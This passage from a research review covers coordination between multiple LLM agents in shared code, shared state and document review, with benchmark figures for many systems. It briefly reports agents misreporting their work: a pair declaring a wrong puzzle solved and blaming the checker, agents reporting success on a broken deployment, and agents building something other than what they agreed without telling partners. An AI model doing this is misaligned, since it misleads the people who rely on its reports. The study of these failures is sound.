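In a set of 14 closely connected pairs, the second agent had often broken the first one's feature. The published tests raised the number of successful pairs in this set from five to eight. In another 14 pairs, where this failure did not occur, the number fell from nine to eight, and in a mixed set of ten it fell from five to four. CooperBench concludes that the method repairs one specific failure and otherwise adds work.

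The evidence is thin because each figure comes from one run, and the researchers measured the improvement on the same pairs in which they had first found the failure. Some of those pairs might have passed on a second attempt anyway. It is also unclear whether the tests helped by acting as a commitment to a partner. By the researchers' count, taking turns never lost a feature that a single agent had managed to build, so a single agent had also failed on the repaired features. The method may have helped mainly by making the first agent test its own work.

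Splitting the work between parallel agents and merging it at the end was worse, and over 28 pairs it lost seven features that a single agent had built. A planner tried to give each agent its own region of the code, yet in one version 12 of 14 merges conflicted. Features needed small changes outside their region, such as a new line in a shared list of imports, and nobody could know about these before writing the code. The planner in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* also depends on separate areas, so it could have the same problem. But CooperBench deliberately uses features that overlap, so its tasks are close to the worst case for such planning.

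Taking turns avoids the problem because the second agent can read everything the first has done, but it gives up the time that working simultaneously might save. In a simple test with separate files, two agents took 4.1 seconds working simultaneously and 8.0 seconds taking turns.

### Common ground in mazes and puzzles

Pairs of agents also fail at tasks other than coding. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Two copies of a model each saw a map with about half the squares hidden, and they had to agree on every move. For comparison, one agent received both incomplete maps. Nearly all the models did worse in pairs, including some that solved the mazes almost perfectly alone.

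In one conversation, a copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row and column without saying so, and its partner read them as column and row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so neither revealed the mistake. When the partner reported a wall at (1,2), the first agent accepted this, although its own map showed an open square there. The finance and market workers in the pump company example had the same problem with the word "revenue".

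Better pairs prevented such mistakes in the first message. OpenAI's o3 opened by explaining how it numbered the rows and columns, listing what it saw in each square and asking about the hidden ones. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini mentioned only the squares next to the start. On a scale from 0 (no progress) to 1 (goal reached), two copies of o3 scored 0.88 and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39. A mixed pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second. When it spoke second, o3 tended to imitate its partner's looser style. Having o3 write only the opening message, before a second GPT-4.1-mini took its place, was enough to raise the score substantially. These results come from an earlier generation of models, but they are consistent with the lower rate of conflicts among coding agents that stated a plan in their first turn.

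*PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) also examined how pairs check their results. Copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, held 400 conversations about four kinds of puzzle and solved 60.5 percent. In one kind, the agents had to reproduce a pattern of Xs and Os, and each could place only one of the two symbols. When a checking tool reported that a square was still wrong, both agents in one pair declared the pattern perfect and blamed the tool.

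A language model found 1,621 problems in the conversations. Failures to verify the state of the task made up 34.7 percent of them, and unclear or redundant communication another 17.4 percent. But verification problems were more common in successful conversations (89 percent) than in failed ones (70 percent), perhaps because successful pairs checked more often and so had more chances to check badly. Ignoring feedback distinguished the two groups much better, occurring in 79 percent of failed conversations and 22 percent of successful ones.

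Hernandez and Wilson then added instructions to prevent each kind of problem, such as to never resubmit a rejected answer and to confirm a shared understanding before going on. Success rose to 70.5 percent in 200 new conversations. This gain from prompting is larger than Khatua and colleagues found with code, but the instructions covered individual reasoning as well as teamwork. Hernandez and Wilson did not test a single agent with all the information, so it is unclear from their figures how much of the failure came from working as a pair.

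### Agents that do not know about each other

More recent models have not narrowed either gap in the hardest cases. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (November 2026), Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In their setting, two developers each give their own agent a separate request for the same program, and at first neither agent knows the other exists.

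In 70 of the 155 tasks the requests are complementary, so the two agents' code has to fit together. One agent may write a function that returns a list, for example, while the other writes code that expects a dictionary, a different data structure. In the other 85, which the researchers call contradictory, both requests change the same code in ways that clash. One developer wants a sorting function to ignore capital letters, and another wants it to sort in descending order. A single function can do both, but an agent that knows of only one request may replace the line that the other agent also needs to change.

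With Opus 4.8, one agent given both requests solved 62 percent of the contradictory tasks, while two agents unaware of each other solved 16 percent. On complementary tasks, the figures were 86 and 57 percent. A single agent that could also run the tests solved 98 percent of the contradictory tasks and all the complementary ones, so the model could do the coding. Agents that took turns on the same code succeeded in around half of the cases.

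These figures describe difficult pairs rather than ordinary work. The researchers kept a contradictory task only if the two reference solutions failed when merged, so agents that each solve their own part in the obvious way will usually produce code that fails when combined. The results of the attempted remedies are more informative. Telling an agent that another was at work did not help significantly, and letting the agents message each other recovered only a small part of the loss while using more tokens.

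The agents' messages were mostly relevant. Unlike the pair working on Jinja, which never discussed the default value, these agents usually brought up the shared code that mattered. But some read the messages too late or not at all. Others agreed on a design and then built something else without telling their partners, who had no chance to adapt. The mismatch became visible only when the tests ran on the merged program.

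## Software that keeps the shared state for the agents

Agents that work in separate copies of a program, like the pairs in CooperBench, often find conflicts only when they merge their work. If they share one live copy, they can see one another's changes immediately, but anything an agent has read may go out of date while it works. Engineers call this a *stale read*. The agent's context keeps the file as it was when the agent read it, and nothing corrects it unless the agent rereads the file or the harness adds a notice.

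*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a stale read on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers that runs many small services. Each service starts from a packaged file called an image, and a faulty update had left three services with a bad image. Agent A had to find and repair all three. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one of them, the geo service, with the same image as the original.

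Agent A listed the services before the trial copy existed. Agent B read geo's image 4.5 seconds into the run, while it was still bad, and created the copy 1.6 seconds later. At 8.2 seconds A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the bad image and would have served it to real users at the next release. A's closing check listed the copy, but A judged it to be outside its task.

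Taking turns would have prevented the problem, but a cleaner division of the work would not, because the two agents never changed the same thing. If A goes first, B copies a repaired image. If B goes first, A finds four faulty services instead of three. Database engineers call simultaneous changes *serializable* if taking turns in some order could have produced the same result. The changes A and B made were not serializable, because neither order produces the result they left.

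### Version numbers, step by step

Optimistic concurrency control, which Kung and Robinson described for databases in 1981, gives this guarantee without making any agent wait. Suppose two agents share the code of an online shop. The file "prices" is at version 3 and contains a function that returns an order's total in dollars. The file "invoice" is at version 5. Agent A has to change the function to return cents, and agent B has to print the total on the invoice.

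1. A reads version 3 of "prices". B reads the same version, along with version 5 of "invoice". Neither takes a lock.
2. A submits a new "prices" and declares that it is based on version 3. That is still the current version, so the software accepts the change and raises the number to 4.
3. B submits a new "invoice", based on "prices" 3 and "invoice" 5. Nobody has touched the invoice, but "prices" is now at version 4, so the software refuses the write.
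4. B reads "prices" again, finds that the function now returns cents, adds a division by 100 and resubmits. Both versions are now current, so the software accepts the change, and "invoice" moves to version 6.

If the software had compared only the version of the file B was changing, it would have accepted the first attempt, and a 45-dollar order would have appeared on the invoice as 4,500 dollars. The software also has to check and write in one uninterrupted step. Otherwise A's change could arrive after the software checks B's change but before it writes it.

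Heng (2026) states in *Global Coherence* that agents writing to shared state get the same result as if they had taken turns, provided that every write lists everything it depended on, every change raises a version number, and nothing can come between the check and the write. The list is the difficult part for a language model, because it must include even a price that the agent read five turns ago if that price influenced the change. Lyu and colleagues cite a system that tried to reconstruct such lists from network traffic, but 74 percent of the agents' reads left no trace there.

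Even a complete list does not prevent changes that conflict in meaning. Suppose A next reads version 4 of "prices" and writes a new file for refunds, while B reads version 4 of "prices" and version 6 of "invoice" and adds sales tax to the invoice. A rounds half a cent of tax down and B rounds it up. Neither has read the file the other is writing, so the versions they read are all still current and the software accepts both changes. A customer who returns an order may now get back a cent less than they paid. Taking turns might not have prevented this either, since the second agent might never have opened the first agent's file.

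### The price of starting again

A refused database transaction loses a few milliseconds when it restarts, but an agent that restarts can lose minutes of work. Lyu and colleagues compared coordination methods on ten pairs of tasks that they had built to conflict, with ten trials per method and the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. Without coordination, the agents were about 1.5 times as fast as agents taking turns, but only 13 percent of trials ended correctly. Optimistic control with a full restart was slower than taking turns (0.93 times the speed) and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Locks were only 1.04 times as fast as taking turns, because the agents read widely at the start, locked everything they read, and then each waited for the other to release something.

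The researchers' method replaces the restart with a notice. When A repaired geo, the software notified B that the image had changed. B reread the image, concluded that the change affected only one setting of the trial copy, and corrected that setting. This took 6.4 seconds, compared with about 29 for the restart. Across all ten pairs, agents with notices were 1.4 times as fast as agents taking turns but used 15 percent more tokens. In five of the 100 trials, an agent received a notice and wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant.

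Notices can also set off an endless loop of corrections. If one agent must set *x* to half of *y* and another must set *y* to half of *x*, each correction makes the other's work outdated. The software prevents this by ranking the agents at the start and sending notices only down the ranking. It also prepares a way to undo each change before making it. Payments and emails cannot be undone, so they have to wait until all higher-ranked agents have finished.

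Every pair in this experiment was bound to conflict, which is the worst case for optimistic control. Optimistic control loses little when agents rarely work on the same material.

### STORM and the shared folder

STORM, the system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), keeps optimistic control but refuses a single write instead of restarting the agent. A manager agent gives each of several engineer agents its own set of files and reviews the results. The engineers work in the same folder, through an editing tool that gives every file a version number and records what each engineer has read. When an engineer submits a change, the software checks every file that engineer has read and refuses the write if any recorded version differs from the current one.

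When the software refuses a change, it sends the engineer the current text of the file, a list of what has changed since the engineer last read it, and the names of any other files that are out of date. The engineer still has its earlier work in context and can adapt the change. The software also briefly reserves the file for the engineer, so that another engineer cannot immediately make the second attempt out of date.

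Each engineer must put a one-line comment above any code it changes, giving its name and the purpose of the change, such as "engineer_1: validate numeric inputs before summing". These comments replace messages between the engineers, and other engineers have to preserve them. In the online shop, a comment about rounding tax could have alerted B, but only if B had opened A's file.

Liu and colleagues tested STORM on Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 Python libraries with the working code removed and the tests left in place. They compared it with a single agent and with a team whose engineers worked in separate copies. Both teams had up to four engineers. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with costs and times totaled across all 16 libraries.

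| Measure | One agent | Team with separate copies | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed, average per library | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Tests passed, all libraries pooled | 20.7% | 24.6% | 46.2% |
| Cost | $66 | $212 | $292 |
| Time | 6.5 hours | 8.6 hours | 12.9 hours |

STORM helped most where files depended closely on one another. In these libraries, it passed an average of 70.9 percent of the tests, compared with 36.3 percent for the team with separate copies. Some libraries did not suit a team. On chardet, which detects how a text file is encoded, the single agent passed 99.7 percent of the tests, compared with 22.1 percent for STORM.

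STORM also beat separate copies on both measures with two other models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the single agent had a higher average per library than STORM with both (75.3 against 70.5 percent, and 65.2 against 63.2), even though Liu and colleagues limited it to 100 steps, while a team could take 370 before any retries. The comparison between the two teams is therefore the better test of STORM.

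STORM's advantage was smaller on PaperBench, where agents write the code needed to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers and a language model grades it. With Sonnet, STORM scored 74.1, separate copies 72.7 and the single agent 68.7. On one paper whose parts divided cleanly into separate files, separate copies scored 98.2 and STORM 72.8.

Two further tests on Commit0-Lite suggest where the gain came from. When the engineers shared a folder without version checks and were only told to stay out of one another's files, they passed 24.0 percent of the pooled tests, about the same as with separate copies. Adding version checks raised this only to 26.6 percent, while adding comments as well raised it to 46.2 percent. The comments may account for most of the gain, or they may have worked well only because the shared folder let engineers read them while the code was still changing. A test with comments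 and no version checks would distinguish these explanations.

Larger teams passed more tests but had more conflicts. As the limit rose from two engineers to eight, the share of pooled tests passed rose from 38.2 to 69.7 percent, and the cost rose from $199 to $429. Between four and eight engineers, the share of first-round tasks that overlapped with another engineer's files rose from 21.7 to 35.1 percent, and the share of submissions the manager accepted fell from 81.2 to 67.1 percent.

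Liu and colleagues acknowledge that STORM still refuses an edit when two engineers change unrelated functions in the same file, so engineers may have to take turns on a heavily used file. They also acknowledge that engineers can change files with ordinary system commands, which STORM notices only afterwards. In nearly all failed runs, STORM had accepted changes to the same file from several tasks, as well as changes outside a task's assigned files. These edits did not fit together even though they had started from current versions. Because STORM's manager assigns the tasks, engineers cannot keep choosing easy ones, a problem Cursor had with the same technique.

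### Merging without refusals

Software can also accept all changes and combine them automatically. A *conflict-free replicated data type*, or CRDT, gives each participant a copy of the data and combines changes by fixed rules, which guarantee that all copies end up identical regardless of the order in which the changes arrive. In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), up to five agents wrote in the same program this way. If two agents insert code at the same place, the rules keep both insertions and determine their order. An agent claims a task in a shared list by writing its name next to the task, waiting 50 milliseconds and checking that its name is still there.

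Pugachev had Claude Sonnet 4.5 build six small web programs 100 times each, with agents working in parallel in half of the runs. The agents' copies of the code always ended up identical, and nobody had to resolve a merge conflict. But the rules for merging edits work on characters and don't account for what the code means, so a merged program can define the same variable twice or pass text to a function that requires a number.

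Pugachev's estimates of how often this happened are inconsistent. From an inspection of 60 runs, Pugachev estimates that 5 to 10 percent had such clashes, but also gives rates of 20 percent for simple tasks and 80 percent for complex ones, which cannot average to 10 percent or less. The compiler's error counts are firmer evidence that identical copies do not guarantee a working program. Even the tic-tac-toe games, which had the fewest errors for their length of any programs built by agents in parallel, averaged about seven errors each. Merging was probably not the main cause, because agents working one after another made more errors for the same amount of code than parallel agents did in five of the six tasks.

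Parallel agents took between 21 percent less and 39 percent more time than agents working in sequence, depending on the task. The three tasks that took longer were the ones in which the parallel agents wrote 82 to 189 percent more code.

CRDTs suit changes whose order does not matter, such as adding items to a list. Lyu and colleagues point out that order does matter for most business rules, and that a CRDT cannot enforce a condition that spans several pieces of data. If two agents withdraw money from an account at the same time, every copy will show the same balance, but that balance may be below zero.

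### Agreeing before an action takes effect

In *CoAct*, a system presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, agents search, read and calculate independently, but they choose together any action that changes a shared or outside system. They post short notes to a shared memory about findings that bear on a decision. For example, several agents could look up alternative flights for a customer, but none could cancel the booking alone.

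On tasks in mathematics, web research, financial analysis and user assistance, CoAct did better than a single agent, parallel agents that did not communicate, and agents that communicated without a fixed structure. It also used messages more efficiently than free discussion did. Adding agents or using a stronger model did not always improve the results.

Agreement in advance is most useful for actions that cannot be undone, because a version check that fails after an email has gone out comes too late. But agreement does not protect against stale reads. If all the agents rely on the same outdated booking record, they can agree on the wrong cancellation, so the software should still check the record's version just before it acts.

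The notes need to be short because every agent has to read them. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) points out that the early literature on blackboards assumed that readers could scan a growing record with little effort. For language models, reading becomes the bottleneck. If ten agents each post ten notes and every agent reads all of them, the team does 1,000 readings, and doubling the team to twenty agents raises that to 4,000.

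### Situations that look the same

All these methods fail if the information that determines whether a change is correct never reaches the agent or the software that checks the change. Heng gives an exact condition for when an agent has enough information. Several possible states of the world may produce the same observation, which for a language model is its context. Heng proves that a rule for choosing actions from observations can be valid in every state if and only if, for each observation, some action is valid in all the states that produce it.

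To prove this, suppose such a rule exists. When the agent observes *y*, the rule picks the same action whichever state produced the observation, so that action must be valid in all the states that could have produced it. Conversely, if the states that could produce each observation share a valid action, the rule can pick that action.

Suppose agent B in the online shop knows only that the function returns a number. B should print the number as it is if it is in dollars, but divide it by 100 if it is in cents. No code is right in both cases, and B cannot work out which case it is in by thinking longer. But B may be allowed to open the file first, which is a valid step in either case and gives it a new observation. The theorem rules out a guarantee only when no such step is available.

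If two states look the same to the whole team, the agents cannot tell them apart by exchanging messages, because everything they send is based on what they have already seen. Discussion can help only when one agent has seen something the others have not.

An agent that cannot tell the states apart can still guess. Suppose *k* states look alike and no action is valid in more than one of them. The probabilities that the guess is valid in each state then add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is no higher than 1/*k*. With ten such states, no strategy can guarantee better than a 10 percent chance of success. Choosing with equal probability among *k* actions, one valid in each state, achieves exactly 1/*k*.

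The odds improve when different states share some valid actions. If the valid actions are *a* or *b* in one state, *b* or *c* in another, and *a* or *c* in a third, a random choice among the three actions is right two-thirds of the time in every state. Extra information also helps: when four states each need a different action, the answer to one yes-or-no question can raise the guaranteed success rate from a quarter to a half. The bound describes only the worst case. If one state is far more common than the others, an agent that always assumes that state will usually be right.

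Heng tested the theorem with logs of 60 events in which three teams changed, reverted or restored a shared setting. The model, GPT-6 Sol, had to name the version in force at the end. It solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last event. When Heng hid that event, three answers were equally possible, and the model got between 12 and 17 of 40 right, whether it reasoned for longer, worked with a second agent as verifier or took a majority vote. Adding one sentence that stated the current version brought the score back to 40.

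The drop to chance follows from how Heng constructed the tasks, but in a replication, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored below chance. It got at most six of 80 answers right, while guessing would have given about 27. In 76 tasks it named the version in force before the hidden event, as if that event had changed nothing. An agent that lacks a fact may fill the gap with an assumption and do worse than if it had guessed at random.

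Heng notes that the underlying idea is old in both machine learning and the study of computer networks. The theorem is close to a restatement of its definitions, but developers can use it to diagnose why a team failed. They can look for two situations that needed different actions but that the agents could not tell apart, and then give the agents the missing fact.

### A beam that is 1.016 metres long

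Agents can also hold inconsistent records even when they have all the information between them. In Heng's example, three agents work on the same steel beam. The design agent records its length as 1 metre and converts this to 1,000 millimetres for the fabrication agent. The fabrication agent works in inches and divides by 25 instead of 25.4, which gives 40 inches. The cost agent converts this back at 0.0254 metres to the inch and gets 1.016 metres.

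Each conversion looks plausible and can be reversed without loss, so an agent that checks only that its own conversion reverses correctly finds nothing wrong. The error appears when the length is converted all the way around the loop and compared with the starting value. For three agents in a triangle, one such comparison is enough to detect a wrong factor, but not to identify which one it is. When agents exchange information only in a chain, or only through a central agent that holds all the shared values, there are no loops, and checking each pair is enough.

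Heng also tested language models for this failure. The agents matched terms between several vocabularies for describing academic conferences, and each call to the model covered one pair of vocabularies. In 9 of 40 tasks, the combined matches formed a chain that made two different terms in the same vocabulary equivalent. A check on the whole network found all nine errors, but checks on single pairs found none. Heng had chosen tasks in which such a conflict was possible, so the rate does not apply to ordinary work.

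Repairing the errors was less successful. The software notified every agent on a faulty chain, and each removed its own match. The agents deleted 47 matches in total, although nine well-chosen deletions would have been enough, and the average accuracy score fell from 0.796 to 0.774.

### A budget for the whole team

Some rules apply to a team as a whole and not to any one member. If two agents share a budget of 10 and have spent nothing, either may spend 6, but if both do, they will spend 12 and exceed the budget. Neither can prevent this by checking only its own spending.

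Heng studied such a limit in TeamBench, a set of tasks for a planner, an executor and a verifier with different permissions. In one task, the three agents could run at most 20 commands between them. The table shows the results with GPT-6 Sol.

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit | Commands used |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Team that sees the running count | 4 of 5 | median 29 |
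| Harness refuses further commands | 0 of 5 | 20 in every run |
| Separate quotas for executor (14) and verifier (6) | 0 of 5 | at most 20 |

Showing the agents the count cut the median number of commands from 70 to 29, but it did not keep them within the limit. With five runs per arrangement, the difference between four violations and none would arise by chance about once in 40 experiments.

Teams using the harness could not exceed the limit of 20 commands, because the software refused the 21st. It refused up to 32 commands in a run, which could have kept the teams from getting their work done. But their average score for partial progress was 0.874, slightly above the ordinary teams' 0.860. Only two of the five runs completed the task in full, so staying within the limit did not ensure success.

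Teams with quotas scored 0.960 and completed four of five runs, but Heng had dropped one grading requirement for them, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Quotas need no central count while the team works, but the executor cannot use the verifier's unused commands. This matters when nobody can predict how many commands each agent will need.

### A change that someone undoes

A version check ends when the software accepts a change, so it cannot detect a later reversal. Heng created this situation in τ²-bench Telecom, a test in which an agent acts as a phone company's assistant and a simulated customer operates the phone. After the assistant changed a record in the company's system, Heng restored the old value without notifying the assistant.

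There were three such tasks with five runs each. Without any checks, the average score was 0.00. When software checked each change against the company's rules as it was written, one of the 15 runs succeeded, for an average of 0.07. Heng's harness also kept checking whether accepted changes were still in place. When one disappeared, it sent the assistant a single notice. The assistant repeated the change in all 15 runs, and the average score was 1.00.

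In ten other runs, a figure changed after the assistant had read it but before the assistant acted on it. The assistant used the old figure every time with the ordinary rule checks, and never with version checks. The benchmark gave full marks in both cases because its grader does not penalise decisions based on outdated information, so developers who rely on such scores could miss stale reads.

The harness had no advantage on seven tasks in which the changed fact broke a rule that the ordinary checks already covered. Both arrangements prevented every violation and scored 0.86. Heng predicted this tie, and also expects any simple program that regularly compares the actual records with the intended ones to match the harness on undone changes. The results therefore support watching the right records more than they support Heng's particular design. They do not show how often records change unnoticed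 in real use, because Heng chose which failures to build into the tasks.

### Rules that someone has to write

The harness could enforce the limit of 20 commands because Heng had specified both the number and what counted as a command. An earlier version of the experiment failed because neither was consistent. The software counted entries in a ledger inside the task, while the grader counted commands. The instructions gave limits between 15 and 30, but the grader always used 20. The teams ran 22 to 67 commands, and the safeguard made no difference to the results.

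Rules also change, and then the software may need facts that it did not need before. Heng simulated 200 purchasing projects, without language models, and had new approval requirements take effect during the projects. Software that kept the old rules accepted 3,961 invalid purchases in 40,000 checks. Software that had the new rules but lacked the additional facts they required blocked 2,618 valid purchases.

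A third version searched for pairs of situations that looked the same in the current records but needed different decisions, then added a record that distinguished them. It made neither kind of mistake, and the records it needed cost 28 percent as much as the full set. In 50 projects, none of the available records showed that a purchasing freeze had taken effect, and the software correctly reported that it could not decide.

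This search works only for possibilities that someone has included in the model. Heng gives the example of a team whose members all still have a budget of 10,000 dollars on record after an instruction from outside the system has cut it to 5,000. The records agree with each other, and every check passes.

Many requirements of shared work are also hard to write as software checks, such as whether two features make sense together or whether two figures in a report contradict each other. STORM leaves such questions to the agents and provides comments to help them decide. Some of these requirements can become rules once a person or an agent has noticed the problem. For example, a short test could check that refunds and invoices in the online shop round tax the same way, but someone would first have to notice that both files round it.

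## Contradictory figures in a set of legal documents

Contradictory facts in documents, like the tax rounding in the online shop, are found only when someone sees both and notices that they disagree. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents catch contradictions planted in legal files and traces where in the work the conflicting figures are lost.

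The files came from a benchmark published by Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. In 11 of its tasks, an agent reviews a company's documents, as lawyers do before a deal, and writes a report on anything that should worry the client. Zhang and colleagues took numbers that appeared in several documents and changed them in some folders but not others. This created 73 contradictions, five to seven per task. The agents received the usual instructions, with no hint that anyone had altered the files. To get credit for a contradiction, they had to point it out in the report, say that someone needed to reconcile the figures, and compare the numbers correctly. Another language model graded the reports.

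The researchers compared three arrangements:

- *One agent* reads the documents and writes the report.
- With *optional delegation*, a lead may read documents itself, start workers, and give them overlapping material.
- With *required delegation*, each worker reads its own share of the documents, and the lead combines their findings without opening any document.

GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did every task twice in every arrangement, which gave each arrangement 438 chances to catch a contradiction. All arrangements had the same budget for each task, and if agents finished with much of it left, the software had them keep revising the report. Average use stayed between 95 and 102 percent of the budget, so no arrangement did better simply by using more computation.

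### Where the second figure disappears

The researchers' software checked for both figures of each contradiction at four stages: in the text that agents' tools returned from the documents, in the workers' reports, in everything available to the lead, and in the final report. *Pair recall* at a stage is the fraction of all contradictions for which both figures are present. It is calculated across all agents together, so a pair counts as read even if two workers each read one figure. Detection is measured separately because both figures can appear in a report with no mention that they conflict.

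| Stage | One agent | Optional delegation | Required delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both figures read | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both in workers' reports | no workers | 12.8% | 24.4% |
| Both available to the lead | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Both in the final report | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Contradiction detected | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

When delegation was required, teams read both figures for 301 contradictions, compared with 220 for single agents. Most of this increase came from Haiku, which read far more in a team than alone. But the teams detected 58 contradictions, while the single agents detected 71. A gap of 13 in 438 could easily be due to chance, but the extra reading did not lead to better detection.

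The largest loss came when the workers wrote their reports. Of the 301 pairs they had read between them, they reported both figures for only 106, or 35.2 percent. All 106 reached the lead. A worker has no reason to list a figure as a problem if it conflicts only with a figure in another worker's folder. Telling workers to report everything important would not solve this, since they cannot know which figures are important without seeing the other documents.

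Single agents also missed contradictions after reading both figures. GPT-5.6 Luna, working alone, read both figures for 102 of its 146 contradictions and detected 23. Haiku read both for only 31 and also detected 23. The software counted a figure as read whenever it appeared in text returned by a tool, including search excerpts, so an agent may have paid no attention to some of the figures counted.

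Optional delegation had the highest detection rate with all three models, but for different reasons. Haiku started workers in all 22 runs, and its detection rate nearly doubled, from 15.8 to 30.1 percent. The two GPT models started workers in fewer than half of their runs. Those workers reported both figures for just one contradiction per model, so the leads must have done nearly all the useful reading. The GPT models' improvements over a single agent, 7.5 and 2.1 points, are small enough to be due to chance. The evidence for optional delegation therefore comes mainly from Haiku, whose lead had workers and could also open the documents.

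### One reader or two

Zhang and colleagues then divided the 301 pairs by who had read them. One worker had read both figures in 111 pairs, while in the other 190 different workers had each read one figure, which the researchers call *split* evidence. For comparison, they looked up how the single agent, using the same model, had done on the same contradictions.

| Who read the figures in the team | Cases | Workers reported both | Team detected | Single agent detected |
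|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker read both | 111 | 49.5% | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Different workers read them | 190 | 26.8% | 10.0% | 18.9% |

The teams did better than a single agent when one worker had both figures, perhaps because that worker had fewer documents to track. They did worse when the figures went to different workers, which happened in nearly two-thirds of cases. In all of these cases the team had read both figures, whereas the single agent may have missed one, so the comparison, if anything, favours the team.

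Even when both figures reached the lead, detection depended on whether the same worker had supplied them. The team detected 72.2 percent of the contradictions when one worker supplied both figures and 17.1 percent when they came from separate workers. The single agent detected 33.3 and 28.6 percent of the same contradictions, respectively. These groups are small, with 72 and 35 cases, but the difference between the team's two rates is far too large to be chance.

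The likely explanation is that a worker who reports both figures has often noticed that they disagree and says so, so the lead only has to keep the warning. With split evidence, the lead receives two ordinary numbers in separate reports and has to think of comparing them. The first report may also have left its context by the time the second arrives. Zhang and colleagues recorded everything the lead had received up to the final report, so their data cannot show whether it ever had both figures in its context at once.

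When two contradictory figures were split between workers, one worker sometimes obtained both before the lead received them. Workers could contribute to a shared draft of the report, so one could read another's figure there and pass on both. A worker could also calculate the missing figure. The published percentages imply that the teams detected 19 contradictions whose figures different workers had read, and that in at least 13 of these, a single contributor gave the lead both figures. The leads themselves therefore seem to have discovered very few contradictions.

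Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested only planted contradictions between numbers, in 11 tasks, with two runs per model. Contradictions in the same task share documents and a report, so the 438 observations are not independent. A manual check found three cases in which the grader had given credit for comparing other figures nearby. The researchers also set the budgets after observing what agents spent, and chose afterwards which versions of GPT-5.6 Luna's reports to grade under required delegation.

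Required delegation also forced the lead to use workers, divided the documents between those workers, and stopped the lead from reading the documents, so the experiment cannot show which of these three changes did the harm. The researchers suggest a cleaner test that would give every team the same evidence and vary only which agent receives it. In the meantime, they advise developers to let workers' reading overlap and to let leads open the documents, although this means that agents will read some documents twice.

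Workers could also list every important figure with its source and definition, even when nothing seems wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not test this kind of structured report. It would help only if someone had specified the right headings, and the team would still have to decide what to do when two entries conflicted.

### Keeping both claims

Many systems that store facts for agents replace an old value with a new one, which hides the contradiction from later readers. *StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) describes a shared memory that keeps both values. Each claim has a subject, a property and a value, along with a time, a degree of confidence and its *provenance*, meaning its source and the agent that supplied it. Agents can add or withdraw claims but cannot erase anything from the history, so two copies of the memory can be combined by pooling their entries.

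In the paper's example, one agent records a project deadline of 25 March and another records 26 March. The developers have declared that a project has only one deadline, so the software shows the two dates as a conflict. An agent that needs a date can choose one, leave the question open or look for more evidence. The software stores the agent's choice separately from the two claims, which remain available to the other agents. Competing claims share a subject and property, just as Hearsay-II's rival readings shared a position in the recording.

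Agents can withdraw a claim by its identification number or by its content. Withdrawal by number removes only one entry, so if another agent has recorded the same wrong date under a different number, the date comes back when the copies are combined. Withdrawing "deadline: 25 March" by content removes every matching entry, including any that arrive later. In a test with 13 corrections, withdrawal by content always worked, while withdrawal by number failed in the three cases where the agent did not have the entry's number.

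Keeping both claims did not make answers more accurate. Volkov and colleagues tested StateFuse on 282 questions about conflicting information from an existing benchmark. It answered 97.5 percent correctly, and so did a memory that kept only the latest value, because that value was usually right. The researchers then applied a rule that declined to answer when the evidence was close. Accuracy fell to 64.9 percent because the rule left 93 questions unanswered, and it prevented only one wrong answer, lowering the share of wrong answers from 2.5 to 2.1 percent.

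Caution was more useful when an agent could check a fact before acting on it. In 50 simulated tasks with the same allowance for checking, agents that saw both claims and could hold back succeeded every time. Agents that saw both claims but had no cautious rule succeeded in 80 percent of the tasks. Agents with only the latest value succeeded in 60 percent and acted on false information in the rest. But Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that a plain list of values did as well as StateFuse in both tests. The results support keeping contradictory claims visible, while the advantage of StateFuse's design is mainly in its corrections.

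This approach works only if agents describe the same fact in the same way. If the finance worker files its figure under "revenue" and the market worker uses "sales", the software will not detect a conflict unless someone has defined the terms as equivalent. The memory also cannot help when a worker never enters a figure, which was the most common problem with the legal documents.

Withdrawal by content can also suppress valid claims, because StateFuse has no operation for reversing a withdrawal. If an agent wrongly withdraws 25 March and better evidence for that date turns up later, the software will suppress the new claim too.

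### Withdrawing what rests on a claim

Withdrawing a wrong figure does not remove the conclusions that agents have drawn from it. Programs called *truth maintenance systems* address this by recording the reasons for each conclusion. The version Jon Doyle described in 1979 stores the statements that directly support each conclusion. If it withdraws one of those statements, it also withdraws every conclusion that has no other support. When it finds a contradiction, it follows these records back to the underlying assumptions and withdraws one of them.

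Doyle's system holds a single consistent set of beliefs, so it has to revise that set to explore an alternative. The system in *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) labels each statement with the assumptions it depends on, which lets it keep contradictory sets of beliefs side by side.

The pump company report shows how this works. Suppose the shared record contains four assumptions:

- F: revenue is 46 million dollars, from the finance worker.
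- M: revenue is 40 million dollars, from the market worker.
- T: the whole market is worth 400 million dollars.
- C: the largest customer accounts for a third of revenue, which is the risk worker's guess.

The agents then draw five conclusions, and the software records the assumptions behind each.

| Conclusion | Calculation | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The market share is 11.5% | 46 ÷ 400 | F, T |
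| The market share is 10% | 40 ÷ 400 | M, T |
| The largest customer brings in 15.3 million | 46 ÷ 3 | F, C |
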